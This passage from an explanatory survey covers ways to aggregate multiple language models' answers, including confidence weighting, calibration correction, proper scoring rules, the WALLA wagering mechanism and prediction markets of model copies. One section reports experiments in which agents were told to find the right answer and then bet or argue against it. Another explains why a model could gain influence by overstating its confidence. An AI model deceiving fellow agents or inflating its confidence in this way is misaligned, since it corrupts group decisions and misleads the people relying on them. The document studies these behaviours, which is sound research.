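| Tian and colleagues | Judging pairs of answers | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Medical exams | 76.5% | 74.4% |
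| Luo and colleagues | General exams | 85.2% | 86.6% |
| Luo and colleagues | School science | 87.4% | 89.2% |

Weighting changed accuracy by about two points at most, in either direction. One reason is that many models nearly always state high confidence, so their votes get similar weights. A vote with a stated confidence of 0.95 has less than a fifth more weight than one at 0.8. Mistral-Nemo, the worst judge that Tian and colleagues tested, chose the correct answer only 20% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 74 percentage points. But no model can have more than one vote, so even this judge couldn't outvote several others.

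A model can help on one subject and do harm on another. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Gemma 2 was the best of the four models on general exams, getting 87% of answers right. On medical exams it got only 63% right and was badly calibrated. Luo and colleagues attribute the poor result of confidence weighting on the medical exams to such weaker, miscalibrated models.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the model that gained most from weighting had learned to give higher confidence at points in its reasoning that were more likely to lead to a right answer. This training rewards correct ranking, which a weighted vote depends on. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the version trained to state its confidence did so in words, while a small network estimated the other two versions' confidence from their internal activity.

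Confidence weighting fails more seriously when better information makes a model less sure. Luo and colleagues built forecasting problems in which the evidence often showed that an apparently likely outcome was close to a toss-up. Only one of four copies of a model saw the evidence, and confidence weighting always ranked that copy last. The combined forecast's relative entropy from the correct probabilities was 0.61 with confidence weighting, compared with 0.26 with equal weights.

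An aggregator could also read the models' reasons. Tian and colleagues had another language model read all the verdicts and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose to 86%, but with GPT-4o it fell to 50%. GPT-4o wrongly overruled the majority 112 times and correctly overruled it only six times. The group's accuracy therefore depends on the one model that makes the final decision.

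### Correcting confidence from a model's record

If an aggregator learns which answers were right, it can correct each model's stated confidence. Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, describes a method that does this separately for low, medium and high confidence. For each model and band, it tracks how often the model has been right and how confident it has been. The correction is

corrected confidence = stated confidence × average accuracy / average stated confidence

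If a model has averaged a confidence of 0.9 in a band but has been right only 60% of the time, the method lowers a new stated confidence of 0.9 to 0.6. Each new result counts for 4% of the averages, so a result loses half its influence after about 17 more in the same band. When a band has few results, the method relies more on the model's record across all bands.

Armstrong proves that letting wrong answers change the record faster than right ones, to punish overconfidence, biases the estimate of a model's accuracy. If wrong answers counted twice as much, a model that is right 80% of the time would appear to be right only 67% of the time.

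Armstrong tested the method on 18 models that wrote computer programs. On BigCodeBench, the hardest of three sets of tasks, the models with higher average confidence tended to be right less often. When one model had solved a task and another hadn't, choosing the more confident model gave the correct program only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Correction raised this to 63%.

With corrected confidence weights, the vote chose a working program on 28% of BigCodeBench tasks, up from 14% with uncorrected weights. The share rose from 88% to 92% on an easier set and did not clearly change on the easiest. None of these figures compares the weighted vote with a plain vote. Programs counted as the same answer only if their code matched exactly, so ties were common. Breaking ties at random reduces the BigCodeBench gain from 14 points to 13.

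The correction can't rank a model's answers if the model's stated confidence doesn't distinguish between them. If a model always reports 0.95, its corrected confidence is just its recent accuracy. The method also needs results for every model. When Armstrong updated only the model with the highest corrected confidence, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after a switch to BigCodeBench grew by 30 to 34 points. Models that the aggregator rarely chose got few updates, much as rarely chosen experts in a mixture-of-experts network get little training.

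Models could also use their records to decide whether to vote. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) studies agents that abstain unless they are sufficiently sure of being right more than half the time. If an agent starts with no view of its own reliability and gets three of its first five answers right, it should be 66% sure that it is better than a coin toss. It then votes if the required certainty is 50% and abstains if it is 75%. A confident agent that is usually wrong would eventually stop voting if it learned honestly from its results. Karge proves that the majority of the agents still voting can become almost certain to be right as the group grows, but the proof assumes that agents make independent errors.

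### Why exaggeration can pay

A company that runs a model may want it to have more influence, especially if the aggregator pays for influence. In a plain confidence-weighted vote, the model would gain the most influence by always reporting a confidence of 1. Scoring past forecasts can deter this, but only if the scoring rule is suitable. The table shows the expected penalty for different reports by a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening.

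| Reported probability | Absolute error | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters always expect a better score from reporting their true belief than from any other report. Squared error and log loss meet this condition, but under absolute error forecasters expect the best score from claiming certainty.

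Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied forecasters who care only about how much weight they will have. An aggregator can easily give them an incentive to report honestly if its goal is to minimise squared error. But when the goal is to minimise absolute error, no rule can guarantee that the aggregator's average regret will shrink to zero with such forecasters, although multiplicative weights can guarantee this with honest ones.

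Even log loss encourages honesty only if the forecaster is trying to minimise it. Under Bayes' rule, a forecaster's weight changes in proportion to the probability it gave to the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7. If it wants to maximise the expected logarithm of its weight, it should report 0.7, as a Kelly bettor would. But if it wants to maximise its expected weight, and the combined forecast is below 0.7, it should report 1 and risk losing all its weight.

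### Wagers as weights

In a wagering mechanism, each model submits a forecast and a wager, and the aggregator uses the wagers as weights. Under the standard design, the weighted-score wagering mechanism, model i receives

wᵢ × (sᵢ − S)

where wᵢ is its wager, sᵢ is its score, and S is the average of all the scores, weighted by the wagers. If the score is one minus the squared error, a forecast that gave the outcome a probability of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.4², or 0.84.

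Suppose two models correctly give a storm a 60% chance of hitting and wager $1 each, while a third gives it 5% and wagers $2. If the storm hits, the third model loses 74 cents and the others gain 37 cents each. If it misses, the third gains 36 cents and the others lose 18 cents each. The payouts always add up to zero. On average, the third model loses 30 cents per storm, although its own forecast implies an average gain of 30 cents.

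If a model estimates that it will beat the others, its expected payout rises with its wager, so it should stake as much as it can. Otherwise it should stake nothing. The wagers therefore show which models rate themselves above the rest, but not by how much. A sincerely overconfident model stakes the maximum.

### Wagers proportional to expected advantage

Luo and colleagues designed WALLA, a family of mechanisms that encourages more informative wagers. First, each model submits a forecast and a wager, and the aggregator combines the forecasts by linear pooling, with the wagers as weights. When the outcome is known, the aggregator scores each model against a baseline bᵢ that depends only on the others' forecasts and wagers. It then pays

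wᵢ × (sᵢ − bᵢ − c × wᵢ)

where c is a positive constant. Because a model can't affect its own baseline, its best forecast is its honest one, however much it wagers.

If a model expects to beat the baseline by an average of A, its expected payout is wA − cw². This is highest at

w = A / (2c)

or at zero if A is negative. With c set to one half, the best wager is simply A. A model with an expected advantage of 0.2 should wager 0.2, for an expected payout of 0.02. If it wagered 0.4 it would only break even, and if it wagered 1 it would expect to lose 0.3. The charge on large wagers thus gives a model a reason not to stake everything it can.

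One version of the baseline is the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers. This lets a model gain an advantage without knowing anything about the event. If two models forecast 0.2 and 0.8 with equal wagers, a third can forecast 0.5 and beat their average score by 0.09 whatever happens. The other version uses the score of the others' pooled forecast, which in this example is also 0.5, so the third model gains no advantage. Either version may pay out more than it takes in, but with the researchers' settings the shortfall is at most 0.5 per question, however many models take part.

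### How WALLA performed

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, all with seven to nine billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and gave each one a small network that chose the model's wagers based on its internal activity. Each network learned only from its own model's payouts. The table gives the share of right answers. The networks had trained on similar medical and general exams but not on the school science questions.

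| Method | Medical exams | General exams | School science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 79.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| Equal weights | 76.5% | 85.2% | 87.4% |
| Weighted by confidence | 74.4% | 86.6% | 89.2% |
| WALLA, average-score baseline | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Central network that sees inside every model | 82.7% | 87.1% | 90.4% |

WALLA did better than confidence weighting in all three tests and nearly as well as a central network with access to every model's internal activity. It beat the best single model only on the medical exams.

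WALLA's advantage was much larger when one model had private information. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered research questions, and for each question one randomly chosen copy saw a relevant abstract. Equal weights gave the right answer 67% of the time and confidence weighting 77%. WALLA gave it 87% of the time, about as often as a copy that always saw the abstract. Weighting the copies by past accuracy could not have achieved this, because all eight would have had similar records. In the forecasting problems where evidence made a model less sure, WALLA had a relative entropy of 0.02, compared with 0.26 for equal weights.

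### A model that sincerely overrates itself

A model's best wager depends on its expected advantage under its own forecast, and that may differ from its real advantage. Suppose each of the three storm models has access to the others' forecasts and uses WALLA with the average-score baseline. The mistaken model's expected advantage is (0.6 − 0.05)², or 0.30, so it wagers 0.30. Each accurate model has a smaller expected advantage and wagers only 0.19, because its baseline includes the other accurate model, which it can't beat.

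The mistaken model gets 45% of the weight, compared with a third under equal weights. The combined forecast is 0.35, whereas equal weights would give 0.42 and the true chance is 0.6. With the pooled-forecast baseline, the mistaken model's share would be 52%. The mistaken model wagers more because it disagrees with the others, and the accurate models wager less because they agree with each other.

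The mistaken model loses an average of 0.14 per storm, but this reduces its weight only if it changes its wagers or runs out of money. In the experiments, the networks learned from their payouts to predict the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is zero whenever the model did worse than its baseline. Learning this way tends to make wagers too large. For the mistaken storm model, the best wager in hindsight is 0.36 when a storm misses and zero when it hits. The average is 0.14, although the model would do best never to wager. If all three models learned this way, the mistaken one would keep about 27% of the weight. Luo and colleagues note that their training method encourages models to keep participating.

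Gemma 2 similarly kept wagering on medical exams although it lost an average of 0.009 per question. When Luo and colleagues recalibrated its forecasts, its average wager fell by about an eighth and its losses halved, but it still wagered on questions where it did badly overall.

### Ten copies in one market

A market in which wealth carries over from one question to the next can also remove mistaken models, because they can go broke. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested such a market with ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Each copy started with $100 and kept its gains and losses over 50 questions about popular misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

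An automatic market maker sold shares in each answer and raised the price as agents bought. In this market, spending d dollars on an answer priced at p moves its price to

1 − (1 − p) × e^(−d/100)

An agent bought shares only if its stated confidence was above the price, and it staked a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference. If an agent with $100 was 95% confident and the price was 0.5, it would spend $45 and push the price to 0.68. A Kelly bettor who ignored the effect on the price would stake $90.

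With ten honest agents, the market favoured the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent. The difference could be due to chance, but the market gained little from having ten agents. Results were similar with five, 20 or 40.

The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. With ρ as this correlation, the earlier formula for how many independent voters three debating agents are worth extends to N forecasters as

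N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For ten copies this is about 1.4, and no number of copies would raise it above 1 / 0.70, which is also about 1.4.

Shared errors also make selection by wealth less effective. When all the copies make the same bet and lose, they all become poorer, but each one's share of the total stays about the same. If two copies are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.70, they give different answers to only about 13% of questions, or six or seven out of 50. With independent errors, they would differ on 42%. Because the copies are equally accurate, which one gains from those disagreements is a matter of luck. Selection worked much better in the language-model market described earlier, where one agent had a clean sensor and could profit by betting differently from the others.

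Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that moves a model towards answers raters prefer. In a model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%, so removing it would reduce accuracy as well as the correlation. Using models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

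Agreement is also hard to interpret when models communicate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* that the winning answer's accuracy was higher than its share of the votes when models solved school mathematics problems separately, but lower when they passed answers along a chain on questions about popular misconceptions.

### Misleading agents in markets and debates

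Begin and colleagues also told some agents to work out the right answer and then bet or argue against it. The table shows how often the market and a debate still reached the right answer.

| Honest agents | Misleading agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

Debate did better than the market when there were at least as many honest agents as misleading ones, but the market did better when most agents were misleading. The market's advantage in that case is outside the margin of error, while some of the other differences are within it.

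The market may have held up because agents carried their money over from one question to the next. Honest and misleading agents tended to be wrong on different questions, so their bets could move wealth between the two groups, which couldn't happen if they made the same errors. Misleading agents that kept losing would have less to bet on later questions, whereas in a debate they could argue as much on the last question as on the first. This explanation is untested, because the researchers didn't compare the market with one that reset everyone's wealth after each question.

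### Traders who must learn from prices

A market can also fail because its traders don't understand what prices reveal. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders separate pieces of information that together determined the value of a share. The traders took turns buying or selling, and all three could see the price.

In one version, each trader knew whether one of three statements was true, and the share paid out only if all three were true, which they were. The first trader knows only that her statement is true, so she should estimate the chance of a payout at one in four and move the price to 0.25. The second can infer that the first saw a true statement, since otherwise the price would have gone to zero, and should move it to 0.5. The third can then work out that the share will pay. If he ignores the earlier price changes, he will think the chance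 is only 0.25 and sell.

A harder version requires traders to learn from a price that doesn't move. Each fact is attached to one trader's name, and each trader knows the other two facts but not their own. The share pays only if exactly two facts are true. Again all three are true, so the share is worthless. The first two traders each see two true facts and should leave the price at 0.5. The third should reason that if their own fact were false, the second trader would have known the share would pay and pushed the price to 1.

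Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models in January 2026. In the two easiest versions, the median probability of the correct outcome was almost 1. It fell to 0.73 in the version where all three facts had to be true and were, and to 0.5 in the hardest version. Letting the traders post comments, giving them more rounds and telling them about earlier results made no clear difference.

Wealth gave little protection against a mistaken trader here, because everyone started each market with £1,000. Under the market maker's formula, that sum could push a price from 0.5 to above 0.9999, so the last trader could set almost any price. Mean performance across markets was much worse than the median because some markets ended with prices that implied near certainty in the wrong outcome. Teams of more capable models had fewer of these extreme failures, and more capable traders earned higher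 profits.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones in the three easier versions. In the hardest version, they failed about as often, but the failures shifted from confidently wrong prices to prices that stayed near 0.5, which log loss penalizes much less.
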